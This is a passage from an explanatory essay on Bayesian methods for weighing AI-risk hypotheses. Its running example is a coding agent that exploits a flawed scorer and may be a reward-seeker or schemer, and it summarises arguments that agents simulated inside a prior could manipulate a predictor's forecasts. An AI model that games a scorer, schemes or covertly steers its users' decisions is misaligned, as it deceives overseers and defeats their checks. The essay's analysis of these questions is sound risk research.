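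- academics mostly have reason to ignore the subject, because papers on it are hard to publish in leading journals;
- journalists have reason to publish sensational claims of both kinds, with a lean towards the frightening ones;
- people who build machine-learning systems have financial and social reasons to say that their work is safe, and there are far more of them than there are people who study catastrophic risk;
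- members of the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on AI risk, had reason by 2023 to give medium-sized probabilities, because their leaders and largest funders were worried too.

The employee concluded that the overall pressure probably produces somewhat more arguments against AI risk than for it.

MIRI's history is good evidence that it didn't adopt its view for money. But it doesn't rule out a filter, because an organisation that sincerely holds a view will still tend to hire people who share it and publish what they write. A search can also find only the counterarguments that somebody has written, and the best one may not exist yet if few capable people have spent years looking for flaws in the argument. People who build AI systems may have reason to dismiss the danger but not to study the arguments closely, so their number is a poor measure of how hard anyone has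 looked for flaws.

### What finding an argument tells us

Suppose a person gives some AI risk a prior of 2% and then reads a persuasive argument that the risk is real. They can't check every step, so they have to decide how much being persuaded should raise their estimate. The evidence to put into Bayes' rule is that people looked for a persuasive argument and found one. The more likely people were to find one even if the risk weren't real, the less this evidence should raise the estimate.

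If they would find one with probability 0.9 when the risk is real and 0.6 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the posterior is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6) ≈ 0.03

If the search found persuasive arguments for only 10% of false dangers, the same argument would raise the probability to about 15%. The table also shows what the person should conclude if the search finds nothing persuasive.

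| Chance of finding a persuasive argument if the risk isn't real | Posterior if people find one | Posterior if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.6 | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The figure can be as high as 0.6 even if everyone is honest and careful. If 18 people independently look for an argument, and each has a 5% chance of finding a persuasive one for a danger that isn't real, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 60%. Readers then see the successful argument but not the failed attempts.

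Several arguments for a scenario may raise its probability little more than one argument would. If three arguments were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they would raise a prior of 2% to about 6.4%. If they all came from one circle of writers, and anyone who found the first would almost certainly have found the others, the posterior would stay close to the 3% that the first argument alone would give.

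We can treat missing rebuttals the same way, which shows what Sempere and the MIRI employee disagree about. We assume that critics could never find a convincing rebuttal if the risk were real. If it isn't real and many critics have tried, they might have had a 50% chance of finding one. Their failure then doubles the odds that the risk is real, so a probability of 3% rises to about 6%. If hardly anyone has tried, the chance of finding one might be only 10%, and their failure raises the probability from 3% to just 3.3%. How long the debate has lasted therefore matters less than how much serious effort critics have made.

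The company should apply the same correction to arguments it likes. It wants to release its coding agent, so its staff will look hard for a case that the agent is safe. Suppose they would find a persuasive one 95% of the time if the agent isn't a schemer and 80% of the time if it is. Finding one should then lower the company's probability that the agent is a schemer only from 10% to about 8.6%. Even that small drop assumes that nobody, including the agent, is deliberately trying to mislead the staff.

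### The highest of many estimates

A related error occurs when people estimate many things and then pay attention to the highest number. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied people who choose the option with the highest estimated value. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the highest one tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to come first if its estimate is too high by chance. In their simplest example, reproduced in the online forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a person who believes it should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

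Publishing only the AI scenario with the highest estimated probability can easily exaggerate that probability, even if the estimators are unbiased. Suppose a team estimates the probabilities of ten scenarios that each have a true probability of 2%, and its estimates of the odds are typically too high or too low by a factor of three. The highest of the ten estimates will typically be around 10%. If the team publishes only that scenario, readers will see a figure about five times too high.

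Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which pulls it back towards a typical value. In the simplest case,

corrected estimate = typical value + w × (original estimate − typical value)

where *w* is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. For probabilities, we can apply the formula to the logarithm of the odds. If the true odds of the scenarios vary about as much as the team's errors do, *w* is 1/2, and an estimate of 10% drops to about 4.5%. If the true odds are all the same, *w* is 0 and the estimate drops to 2%.

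The correction should be small when one option really is much better or worse than the rest. Smith and Winkler found that expected disappointment falls as the true values move further apart, and they kept this finding when they replaced some faulty simulation results in 2007. So if a scenario stands out because it is far more probable than the others, its position is less likely to be due to chance.

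The same selection effect applies to commercial forecasts. A company that compares 20 possible AI products and funds the one with the highest expected revenue will usually earn less than it expected. A developer that tries 20 safety methods and adopts the one with the best test result should expect that method to do worse in use than it did in testing.

Selection also affects which papers about correcting for it get noticed. In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician says he published a similar analysis a year after Smith and Winkler, and it was cited only three times in 20 years. He wonders whether its dry title, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", was part of the problem. He also thinks Smith and Winkler's paper is better, so selection may have been helpful in this case.

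### Risks that are hard to rule out

Some risks stay near the top of people's lists because nobody can show that they are small. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord ranks AI that doesn't share human values as the greatest risk to humanity's future, ahead of nuclear war and climate change, which are far easier to study. Garfinkel argues in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that we should expect such a ranking even from reasonable people.

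He suggests that, for a few risks, someone who has just heard the initial case might reasonably think there is a 10% chance that the risk is a major threat. If that person could get much more clarity, it would have a 90% chance of making them less worried. Researchers can get this clarity about climate change because they have records of past temperatures and models that have been tested. They have had much less evidence to work with on AI.

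Suppose there are six such risks, each starting at 10%, and research can settle five of them. There is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five turns out to be a major threat. In that case, their probabilities drop close to zero, and the sixth leads the list at 10%, although nobody has learned anything about it.

One reader thought Garfinkel's starting figure was too high. He argued that credence in 99 out of 100 ideas of this sort would drop to about 1% on closer study, so the initial credence should be only about 2% even if the remaining idea became certain. Garfinkel replied that his figure applied only to the most plausible risks, and that he would start below 1% for something like the collapse of honeybee populations. Another reader thought the figure was too low, and that 50% might be a reasonable starting point for a technology more powerful than humans. Garfinkel's argument doesn't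 establish which starting figure is right, and he says the prior matters a great deal when there is little evidence to move it.

The 10% already allows for the fact that more information would probably reduce it, so it would be a mistake to reduce it in advance. It is the average of a 90% chance of falling to about zero and a 10% chance of rising to about 100%. Garfinkel compares it to two slot machines that each have a 10% chance of being a type that pays out. If a call to the manufacturer shows that the first machine almost certainly doesn't pay out, a sensible gambler should prefer the second, while still expecting that it doesn't pay out either.

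The optimizer's curse, by contrast, is a reason to lower a figure that someone has calculated without allowing for error, such as the highest of the team's ten estimates. Once the figure allows for error, lowering it again because the risk is speculative would count the same doubt twice.

### When the correction becomes an excuse

The correction for filtered arguments doesn't justify dismissing an argument without reading it, though someone who doesn't want to worry about AI could misuse it that way. As long as people are at least as likely to find persuasive arguments for real risks as for false ones, hearing one can't reduce the probability below the prior. In the example, even a heavily filtered argument raised the reader's probability from 2% to 3%. Going below 2% requires other evidence, such as a long search that produced only weak arguments.

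The correction also matters less when a reader can check the argument, just as anyone can check a proof without knowing why a mathematician looked for it. The case for AI risk mixes steps that readers can check, such as Turner's theorems about avoiding shutdown, with steps that depend on judgement, such as the assumption that an agent's goals will be close to random. A reader who suspects a filter has reason to apply the correction to the assumption but not to the theorems.

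Any estimate of the chance of finding a persuasive argument for a false danger also needs its own evidence. Garfinkel gives the relevant example that many serious people in the 1960s and 1970s wrongly believed overpopulation was an imminent threat to human survival. A person who prefers 0.6 to 0.1 for that chance should be able to list several such cases, along with false alarms that never attracted a good argument. Someone who uses 0.6 for warnings and 0.1 for reassurances should be able to explain why warnings are so much easier to invent.

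## Leaving probability for agents nobody has described

Correcting for biased attention changes the weights of scenarios people have already described, but it can't give any weight to a kind of agent nobody has thought of. The usual remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", and move some probability to it.

### A hypothesis without a likelihood

Suppose the company returns to its first three hypotheses and moves 0.2 of the probability to a catch-all hypothesis, which scales the other three down to 0.40, 0.32 and 0.08. The agent then exploits the flawed scorer. To apply Bayes' rule, the company needs the probability that an agent of some undescribed kind would do that.

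For a reward-seeker, the company could roughly estimate this likelihood from what such an agent wants. The catch-all covers countless agents, and its likelihood is the average of theirs, weighted by how probable each one is within the catch-all. Nobody can list these agents, let alone weight them. The company might at least assume that the average lies between the lowest and highest of its other likelihoods, 0.02 and 0.40.

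| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior if the catch-all's likelihood is 0.02 | Posterior if it is 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goals | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Reward-seeking | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Hidden long-term goal | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Catch-all | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

The posterior of the catch-all could therefore be from about 3% to 36%. If undescribed agents always exploited such flaws, it would be 58%. But the odds of reward-seeking against the intended goals are 16 to 1 in both columns, just as they were without a catch-all. The company can still compare the hypotheses it has described, but it can't tell how much probability they have in total.

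Physicists have the same difficulty with theories that nobody has proposed. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) adds, for each piece of evidence that its main candidates could explain, a separate hypothesis that some other viable theory explains it. The paper notes that the credence a candidate gains depends crucially on the prior credence in these alternatives.

The company could similarly define "an undescribed agent that exploits flaws as readily as a reward-seeker", which has a likelihood of 0.40 by definition. It would then have to decide how much of the 0.2 to assign to this hypothesis. If that share could be anything from none to all of it, and the remaining undescribed agents have a likelihood of 0.02, the range is again 3% to 36%.

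### Why nobody can complete the list

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that researchers regularly fail to think of serious alternatives to their best theories, including ones that fit the evidence they already have. He calls these *unconceived alternatives*. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) cites an early version of this worry from the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked in 1906 whether light had to be either particles or waves, or could be something else. Quantum theory later described light in a way that fitted neither picture.

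Research on AI has had similar surprises, such as emergent misalignment. This record is a good reason to give the catch-all a probability above zero, but we can't work out from it how far above, because we can't count the alternatives nobody has thought of yet.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that a description-length prior solves the problem in theory, because it already covers every reasonable hypothesis. When somebody thinks of a new one, we give it the weight its length determines and update it on all the old evidence, as though it had been there from the start. A hypothesis that just copies out the old evidence would need a long program, so it would start with very little weight.

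However, no program can calculate this prior. Any prior that a program can calculate leaves out at least one hypothesis, as an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam helps to show. Imagine a program that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s by updating such a prior. We can write a second program that runs the first and always outputs the digit to which the first gives the lower probability. When the first program tries to predict this output, it will never give the correct digit a probability above one half, however long it learns. If its prior had given the second program any weight, it would eventually have learned the pattern. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) concludes from results of this kind that no Bayesian can include every possible truth in a prior, "not even in theory".

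Researchers in *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of idealised agents, also point out that an agent is part of the world and much smaller than it, so it can't hold a complete model of a world that includes itself. The true description of the world may therefore lie outside any hypothesis space the agent can represent. AI forecasters have the same problem, especially if the systems they forecast are more complicated than the forecasters themselves.

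A forecaster can cover every possible agent without a complete description of the world by using two hypotheses, "the agent would seize control if it could" and "it would not". But both hypotheses include agents that nobody has described, so the forecaster still lacks a likelihood for those agents under each one.

Another argument for humility comes from David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, who held that we learn about causes and effects only from experience. Some critics of AI forecasts apply this to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system would cause a catastrophe. Nobody has observed such a system, so they argue that reasoning from first principles cannot justify a confident prediction. They add that history depends on too many circumstances for anyone to foresee much of it.

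If this argument works, it also counts against confident predictions of safety. As one reader pointed out, a person who thinks there is a 10% chance they will later have good reason to put the risk above 5% can't consistently put it below 0.5% today (0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005). The argument is weaker where we have some experience, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### Adding a hypothesis late

If the list can't be complete from the start, we need a rule for extending it. Under standard Bayesian updating, a hypothesis that wasn't on the list has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. Wenmackers and Romeijn propose *open-minded Bayesianism*, which takes the probability of a new hypothesis from the catch-all and leaves the ratios between the old hypotheses unchanged.

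In one example, a food inspector tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. This result is over three million times more likely in a careless kitchen than in a careful one, but even in a careless kitchen its probability is only 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. She then realises that her test strips may be contaminated, in which case all five tests were bound to be positive. If she initially considered the three hypotheses equally likely, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

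The inspector had a clue that something was missing from her list, because her result was very improbable under every hypothesis on it. The company's list also left something out, the kludge, but its three hypotheses gave the exploit a total probability of 0.18, so the exploit wasn't surprising. An unsurprising result is therefore weak evidence that a list is complete.

Wenmackers and Romeijn consider two ways to handle the catch-all. One is to write its prior and likelihood as unknown symbols and carry them through every calculation. The other is to leave it out and make every probability conditional on the truth being on the current list. They recommend leaving it out ordinarily and using the symbols whenever a new hypothesis turns up. They accept that the result is only conditional belief. Conditional belief is enough to compare a reward-seeker with a schemer, but not to estimate a risk.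 "If our list is complete, the probability of a schemer is 6%" is of limited use to a regulator when nobody can say how likely the list is to be complete.

Sterkenburg and de Heide found another weakness. A standard Bayesian who has the true hypothesis on a list of this kind will almost certainly come to make accurate predictions as evidence accumulates. The open-minded version loses this guarantee because people can keep proposing false hypotheses fitted to past evidence. Each new hypothesis gets credit for "predicting" what has already happened, then fails later, and someone proposes another.

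They stop new hypotheses from gaining probability from old evidence by treating each one as though it had given that evidence the same probability that the reasoner did at the time. They also limit its prior. In the company's case, a kludge proposed after the exploit with a prior of 0.20 would stay at 0.20 instead of rising to 0.36. This protects the company from explanations that people invent after the event. But it also means that the food inspector can't count her five positive tests in favour of contaminated strips, even though those tests made her suspicious, and would have to run another one.

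The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, who study *unawareness* (not having thought of a possibility at all), object to keeping the old ratios fixed. A new idea can change how well the old hypotheses explain the evidence. Suppose the company's staff realise that the agent may have read its instructions as permission to use any method that passes the tests. They give this a probability of 25%, and think that in that case even an agent with the intended goals would exploit the flaw 80% of the time. The likelihood of the exploit under the intended goals rises from 0.02 to

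0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.215

If the likelihood for a reward-seeker stays at 0.40, the odds of reward-seeking against the intended goals fall from 16 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1. The new idea applies to agents already on the list, rather than describing another kind of agent that the company can take from the catch-all.

*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) finds a similar limit in its own rule for growing awareness, which also preserves ratios. Except in trivial cases, the rule doesn't constrain a person's probabilities when they discover an entirely new dimension of the problem. For example, a company that had always assessed its agents one at a time might learn that agents can adopt aims from one another. It would then have to reconsider every hypothesis on its list, and the old ratios wouldn't determine the new probabilities.

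### Using a range of probabilities

A more direct response to the missing likelihood is to use an *imprecise probability*, which is a range or set of probabilities instead of a single number. The company applies Bayes' rule to every likelihood for the catch-all that it considers reasonable and reports all the results. Likelihoods from 0.02 to 0.40 give a range from 3% to 36%. If the company also allows the prior of the catch-all to be anything from 0.05 to 0.5, the range widens to between 0.6% and 69%.

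Many people object that ranges like this are an illusion, because our choices reveal precise probabilities. Suppose someone offers the company a ticket that pays $1 if its agent turns out to be of a kind nobody has described. If the company would buy the ticket at any price below 20 cents and sell it at any price above 20 cents, it is treating the probability as 20%, even if it states a range.

A company with a range of 3% to 36% can buy below 3 cents, sell above 36 cents, and refuse to trade in between. If the rules force it to buy or sell at 20 cents, its choice doesn't show that its probability is exactly 20%. If it were, the company would be indifferent at 20 cents, and a one-cent discount would be enough to make it buy, but a company with a range may find the choice just as hard at 19 cents.

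Refusing bets can be costly, however. Suppose a dealer offers to sell the company a ticket for 15 cents and then to buy an identical one for 20. Buying loses money on average if the probability is below 15%, and selling does if it is above 20%. The company's range includes probabilities below 15% and above 20%, so if it considered each offer separately, it could refuse both and miss a certain profit of 5 cents. It can avoid this by considering the offers together, but only if it knows that both are coming.

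Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of *infra-Bayesianism* extends imprecise probability to agents that learn in a world too complicated for them to represent. Its hypotheses can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, one might specify that every second digit of a sequence is 0 without giving any probabilities for the other digits. An ordinary hypothesis has to give probabilities for every digit. If the other digits follow a pattern too complicated for the agent to represent, all its ordinary hypotheses may be false while the partial one is true. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result, and under certain conditions it can learn to do about as well as that worst case allows.

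Using partial hypotheses makes the hypothesis space easier to get right, because each one specifies less. But the guarantee still requires at least one of them to be true. For example, the company has no evidence for the partial hypothesis that undescribed agents exploit flawed scorers between 2% and 40% of the time.

Wide ranges can also make it impossible to say which of two actions is better. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that anyone who judges actions by all their consequences for everyone may face this problem. Many of the possible consequences have never occurred to us, so any honest estimate of an action's total value is very imprecise. Intuition doesn't help much on this view, because we have no good reason to think it accurately accounts for things we are unaware of.

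DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restated the argument and asked for critiques. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* examines the premise that to justify preferring one action, we must argue that an idealised agent who could add up all the consequences would give it the higher expected value. The essay points out that we could reach this better-informed agent's verdict indirectly, much as patients choose a treatment because most doctors would choose it for themselves. For undescribed AI agents, though, it is hard to see whose choices we could rely on in this way. Another critic argues that altruists should act as if their probabilities were precise, which makes choices possible but doesn't tell us which probabilities to use.

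The company wants to know what one agent will do. That is a much narrower question than how a decision will affect the whole future, which is what worries DiGiovanni. Some of the company's comparisons also hold across the full range. For example, it has strong reason to repair the scorer whether the catch-all has a probability of 3% or 36%.

### Alternating between stories and estimates

Another approach is to shrink the catch-all by describing more of what it contains. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a regular process for doing this with AI catastrophes. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. The process is meant to move catastrophes from the third group into the second.

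In each round, one team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group, with the skills of insurance underwriters, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The organisers combine these figures with data on real events, publish the result, and commission another story. The separation is meant to stop a vivid story from inflating the estimate, since the second group is free to decide that the event will almost never happen.

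The formal model treats catastrophes as sudden losses that arrive at random, like insurance claims. For each kind of catastrophe, the expected loss per year is

λ × ξ

where λ is the average number of events a year and ξ is the average loss per event. The model compares this process with an analyst who doesn't speculate and who notices only a share π of the imagined risk. That analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. Suppose underwriters expect an imagined event once in 100 years, with a loss of $50 billion. This adds $500 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who notices 20% of it counts $100 million and misses the other $400 million.

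This result measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not the true figure. If the event happens only once in 1,000 years, the true figure is $50 million a year, so the underwriters are too high by $450 million and the analyst who hardly thought about it by only $50 million. Carpenter and colleagues consider underwriters who are too anxious, but their main comparison assumes that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero.

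The model's estimate also excludes unimagined catastrophes. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that people who speculate regularly might become overconfident and underestimate what remains. Under their stopping rule, the organisers should hold another round as long as its expected benefit exceeds its cost. That benefit depends on how bad the next unimagined catastrophe is likely to be, so the organisers would need a view about what the catch-all contains to decide whether to keep exploring it.

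They report no test of the process, and write that the best way to find out whether it is useful is to try it. The nearest precedent is a US government programme on terrorism insurance. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes how the Treasury sends insurers a description of an imaginary attack each year and asks what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that explodes over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The Treasury has collected data this way 11 times, with a response rate of at least 90% among the relevant insurers.

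This shows that insurers can price an event that has never happened, or at least that they will produce a figure when the law requires it. It is weaker evidence for the process that Carpenter and colleagues want. The Treasury asks what an attack would cost, whereas setting a prior also requires estimating the probability that it will happen. Nobody can check the cost estimates against real losses as long as the imagined attacks don't occur. In August 2026 the version for AI was still a proposal.

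### Estimating the unseen share

A large collection of scenarios might seem to offer a shortcut. Biologists who catch animals in a forest can use the *Good–Turing rule*, developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, to estimate the chance that the next animal will belong to a species they haven't seen yet. They divide the number of species they have caught exactly once by the total number of animals caught.

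Suppose the company asks for scenarios about its agent and receives 100 submissions, including 20 scenarios that only one person named. By this rule, the estimated unseen share is 20/100, or 20%. This happens to equal the probability the company gave the catch-all, but the match doesn't confirm that probability.

The rule assumes the submissions are independent, but people who think about AI read many of the same books, papers and websites. Suppose 50 of the 100 contributors thought for themselves, and 30 of their scenarios came from one person each. Applied to those 50 submissions, the rule would give an unseen share of 30/50, or 60%. The other 50 contributors then repeat things they have read, including 10 of those 30 scenarios. Only 20 scenarios now come from a single person, so the estimate falls to 20/100, or 20%, although nobody has thought of anything new. If the second group had repeated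 all 30 scenarios, the estimate would have been zero.

The company could ask contributors for their sources and count each source once, but it can't easily trace ideas that people absorbed years ago. If two people describe the same scenario in different words and the company counts it as two, the estimate will instead be too high.

Even if contributors were independent, the rule would estimate the chance that the next *submission* is new. The biologists' traps sample the animals in the forest, whereas the company's survey samples people's ideas. A kind of agent that nobody can imagine will never appear in a submission, however likely training is to produce it. A high estimate is therefore a sign that the company should keep collecting scenarios, but a low one is no reason to reduce the probability of the catch-all.

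## Hypotheses about agents that try to influence the estimate

The company treats every submission to its scenario survey as an honest attempt to describe a possible agent. But some contributors might describe an agent because they would gain if the company believed in it. A security firm, for example, might submit an attack that only its own product can stop. The company can usually discount such claims by asking how often people make them falsely. This is harder when the claimed stakes are enormous, because even a tiny probability may then seem to justify doing what the contributor wants.

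### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines an unarmed mugger who asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. Pascal always maximises expected utility, and he considers 2,000 happy days twice as good as 1,000, with no upper limit. He thinks there is about one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has magic powers and would keep a promise to use them. The mugger therefore promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is

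10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days

The wallet is worth far less than that to Pascal, so he hands it over.

Assigning lower probabilities to bigger promises protects Pascal only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that Bostrom's Pascal already doubts bigger promises of money more, giving the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of coming back with 100 livres and a much lower chance of coming back with 20,000. But a description-length prior doesn't guarantee that the probability falls fast enough. Changing "10^9 days" to "10^99 days" adds one character. If that character adds eight bits to the description, it divides the probability by 256, while the promise grows by a factor of 10⁹⁰.

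Pascal could instead put a limit on utility. If no outcome is worth more than 10¹⁵ happy days to him, the offer is worth at most a tenth of a day. This limit is fairly generous, since eight billion people who each live for 80 years have about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ days between them. But he would then value a future with a trillion people almost the same as one with a trillion trillion. The limit also protects him only while he is very sceptical, because if he gave the mugger one chance in a trillion, the offer could be worth 1,000 days.

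Another reply is the *leverage penalty*, which the Wikipedia article *Pascal's mugging* credits to the economist Robin Hanson. If a hypothesis implies that one person's choice decides the fate of N people, the penalty divides its probability by roughly N, because very few people can be in such a position. The expected stake then no longer grows with N. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might lead people to dismiss such hypotheses even when they are probable enough to act on. For example, an engineer whose decision really affected 10³⁰ future people would need about 100 bits of evidence to offset the penalty.

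This drawback matters for work on AI risk, because people often justify that work by its effect on the whole future. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub justifies asking for a pint using only plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic, though tiny, chances that everyday actions affect it. A penalty large enough to justify refusing the stranger might also justify rejecting some serious attempts to prevent a catastrophe.

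In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility. This advice resembles Smith and Winkler's correction for the highest of many estimates. Pascal still needs a prior, though, to judge how likely an enormous estimate is to be correct.

Critics sometimes call concern about AI a Pascal's mugging. The comparison fits someone who gives a catastrophe one chance in a quadrillion and worries only because the future is so large, but not someone who gives it a 5% chance.

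### Threats that seem to cancel

The mugger could also be an imagined AI. Suppose someone tells the company that a powerful future AI will punish everyone who delayed its creation, so the company should release its agent at once. A common reply is that some other possible AI would punish everyone who hurried, and that the two threats cancel out.

Let p be the probability of an AI that punishes delay, q the probability of one that punishes haste, and L the loss from either punishment. The net stake is

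(p − q) × L

If the loss is 10¹² and the probabilities p and q differ by only 10⁻⁹, the net stake is still 1,000. If p is one in a million, a difference that small means q is 99.9% of p. The net stake would fall below 1 only if p and q matched to within one part in a million.

We have no reason to expect such a close match, because the agents that might make these threats are not a random sample of possible agents. Any such AI will exist because people built it, which might make threats against delay slightly more common than threats against haste. Or developers might train powerful AIs to value caution, which would have the opposite effect.

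However, inexact cancellation doesn't give the company a reason to obey. If it has no idea which threat is more probable, it could consider net stakes of 1,000 and −1,000 equally likely, and these average to zero. That would apply the principle of indifference again, and the slightest reason to favor either side would make the average nonzero. If the company uses a range of probabilities instead, the net stake could be positive or negative, so the calculation doesn't determine what it should do.

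### Why many people refuse anyway

Many people would ignore the threat without estimating p and q, because a policy of giving in encourages threats. Suppose that whenever people refuse, an AI carries out its threat and loses 1 unit of utility, and that it gains 10 units when they comply. Threatening them benefits the AI on average only if the chance that they will comply is above about 9%. If they reliably refuse, the AI only loses utility. Punishing people later also can't change a decision they made before the AI existed. The threat can work only if people expect the punishment and act on that expectation.

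In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy says that AI projects should commit to not making threats. She defines a threat as an attempt to shape people's incentives that those people would be better off committing in advance to resist. One of her readers imagined two projects that each planned to punish anyone who hadn't supported them. A bystander who didn't know which project would succeed first would have no safe choice.

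*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that the policy works against a mugger who threatens to torture people, but not against Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward. The policy also can't stop an agent that would punish people whatever they did. And it isn't a reason to ignore warnings. If an engineer says that the coding agent will probably delete customers' files, the company should ask whether the files would still be at risk if nobody stood to gain from the company's reaction. If so, the warning is an ordinary prediction, and the company should weigh the evidence for it.

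### Reasoning agents inside a prior

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents could influence an estimate without ever contacting the person who makes it. His argument concerns the description-length prior, which gives shorter programs more weight. He called this prior *malign*, meaning here that agents with their own aims could control some of its predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a 2020 essay by Mark Xu, explains the argument, which has five steps:

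1. The prior doesn't penalise programs for running a long time, so even a short program can simulate a whole universe. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, takes between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the programming language.
2. Intelligent agents may evolve in some of these universes. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes are enough to specify such a universe and a rule for reading its output.
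3. The agents may realise that they live in a short program, and that somebody elsewhere may be using the prior to make predictions.
4. They arrange the part of their universe that the program outputs so that it matches what this user has observed. Bayes' rule then raises their program's probability as less accurate programs drop out.
5. When the user faces an important decision, the agents change the output to steer the user towards what they want.

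Such a roundabout program could be the shortest, although that may seem absurd. Xu compares this to an invented programming language so clumsy that the shortest way to write almost anything in it is to call another language.

The main alternative to the agents' program is one that simulates our universe and outputs what the user's camera records. This program has to specify where the camera is, which takes a lot of bits. The agents also have to pick a target, but they can ignore every target that isn't worth influencing. Xu guesses that they gain a factor of a million to a billion by concentrating on users whose version of the prior favours the agents, and another factor of 1,000 by concentrating on important decisions. Together these save 30 to 40 bits. If the agents' program would otherwise be 30 bits longer than the alternative, saving 40 bits would make it 10 bits shorter, and so 1,024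 times as probable as the alternative.

One objection is that a program that predicts honestly and then switches to manipulation must be longer than one that stays honest. Xu answers that the agents decide to switch for themselves, so the program doesn't have to specify the switch.

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the same case without the description-length prior. In his story, humans ask a superintelligent oracle whether their president will later approve of going to war with an alien neighbour or of giving in to its demands. The oracle reasons that low-compute simulations of this moment probably far outnumber the real one. It also concludes that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to the humans', so they will show the president approving only if the humans give in. The simulators' influence therefore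 doesn't cancel out, and the oracle predicts that giving in will turn out better.

### Whether the agents could do it

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a 2024 post by nostalgebraist, objects that no program can compute the prior, so agents inside a program can't calculate what the prior's users will predict. They could study a computable approximation, but then they would need to show that influencing the approximation also influences the prior. To simulate users of such an approximation, they would have to simulate a world that runs many programs, including their own. This would be so slow that they might not find the decision they wanted to influence until it was too late to influence it.

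A reader replied that influence doesn't require a full simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess whom it will trust without creating a copy of the government. This shows that rough reasoning is sometimes enough, but the expert knows a lot about governments, while the agents would have to predict detailed events in a universe they have never seen.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes a related difficulty with using the prior. Its computable approximations don't always converge, so a real forecaster can't count on both of the advantages that defenders cite, which are that different versions of the prior come to agree as data accumulate and that computable approximations exist.

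People also disagree about how much the agents could know. In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano describes a civilisation that spends billions of years working out how its universe might produce output. A critic answered that the output rule may be unknowable from inside. If it consists of 80 instructions with three equally likely options each, there are about 10³⁸ possible rules, and intelligence won't help anyone guess the right one. Christiano replied that hardly any of these rules would read their output from an ordinary camera on Earth either. The civilisation could try to control many possible outputs at once, for example by rearranging star-sized clumps of matter. This is a good reply, because only the comparison with the straightforward program matters. But nobody has counted the rules, so his claim that the civilisation would win that comparison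 is a judgement.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously than he had before. He thinks the prior's weakness is that it doesn't assume its predictions are made by a computer inside the world. The prior therefore gives a low probability to observations coming from a robot's camera rather than, say, the inside of a star. Simulators who care only about decision-makers would explain why the observations come from the camera, and Wyeth compares this reasoning to "I think, therefore God exists."

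He still lists many obstacles. The simulators' universe must be simple, produce life fairly quickly and have plenty of computing power, and its inhabitants must want to influence other universes. Their hypothesis should also lose probability each time an important decision passes without interference. If it predicts a 10% chance of interference each time, 66 uneventful decisions would cancel a lead of 1,024 to 1. Wyeth quotes Wei Dai, who argues that simulators could avoid this loss by continually starting new simulations from histories in which nothing strange has happened. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

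One of Wyeth's readers suggested refusing to do what the simulators want, as one would refuse to give in to a threat. Another replied that the simulators' influence wouldn't look like a threat. An agent that uses the prior would come to believe that some actions lead to terrible results, and it needs its beliefs to make any decision.

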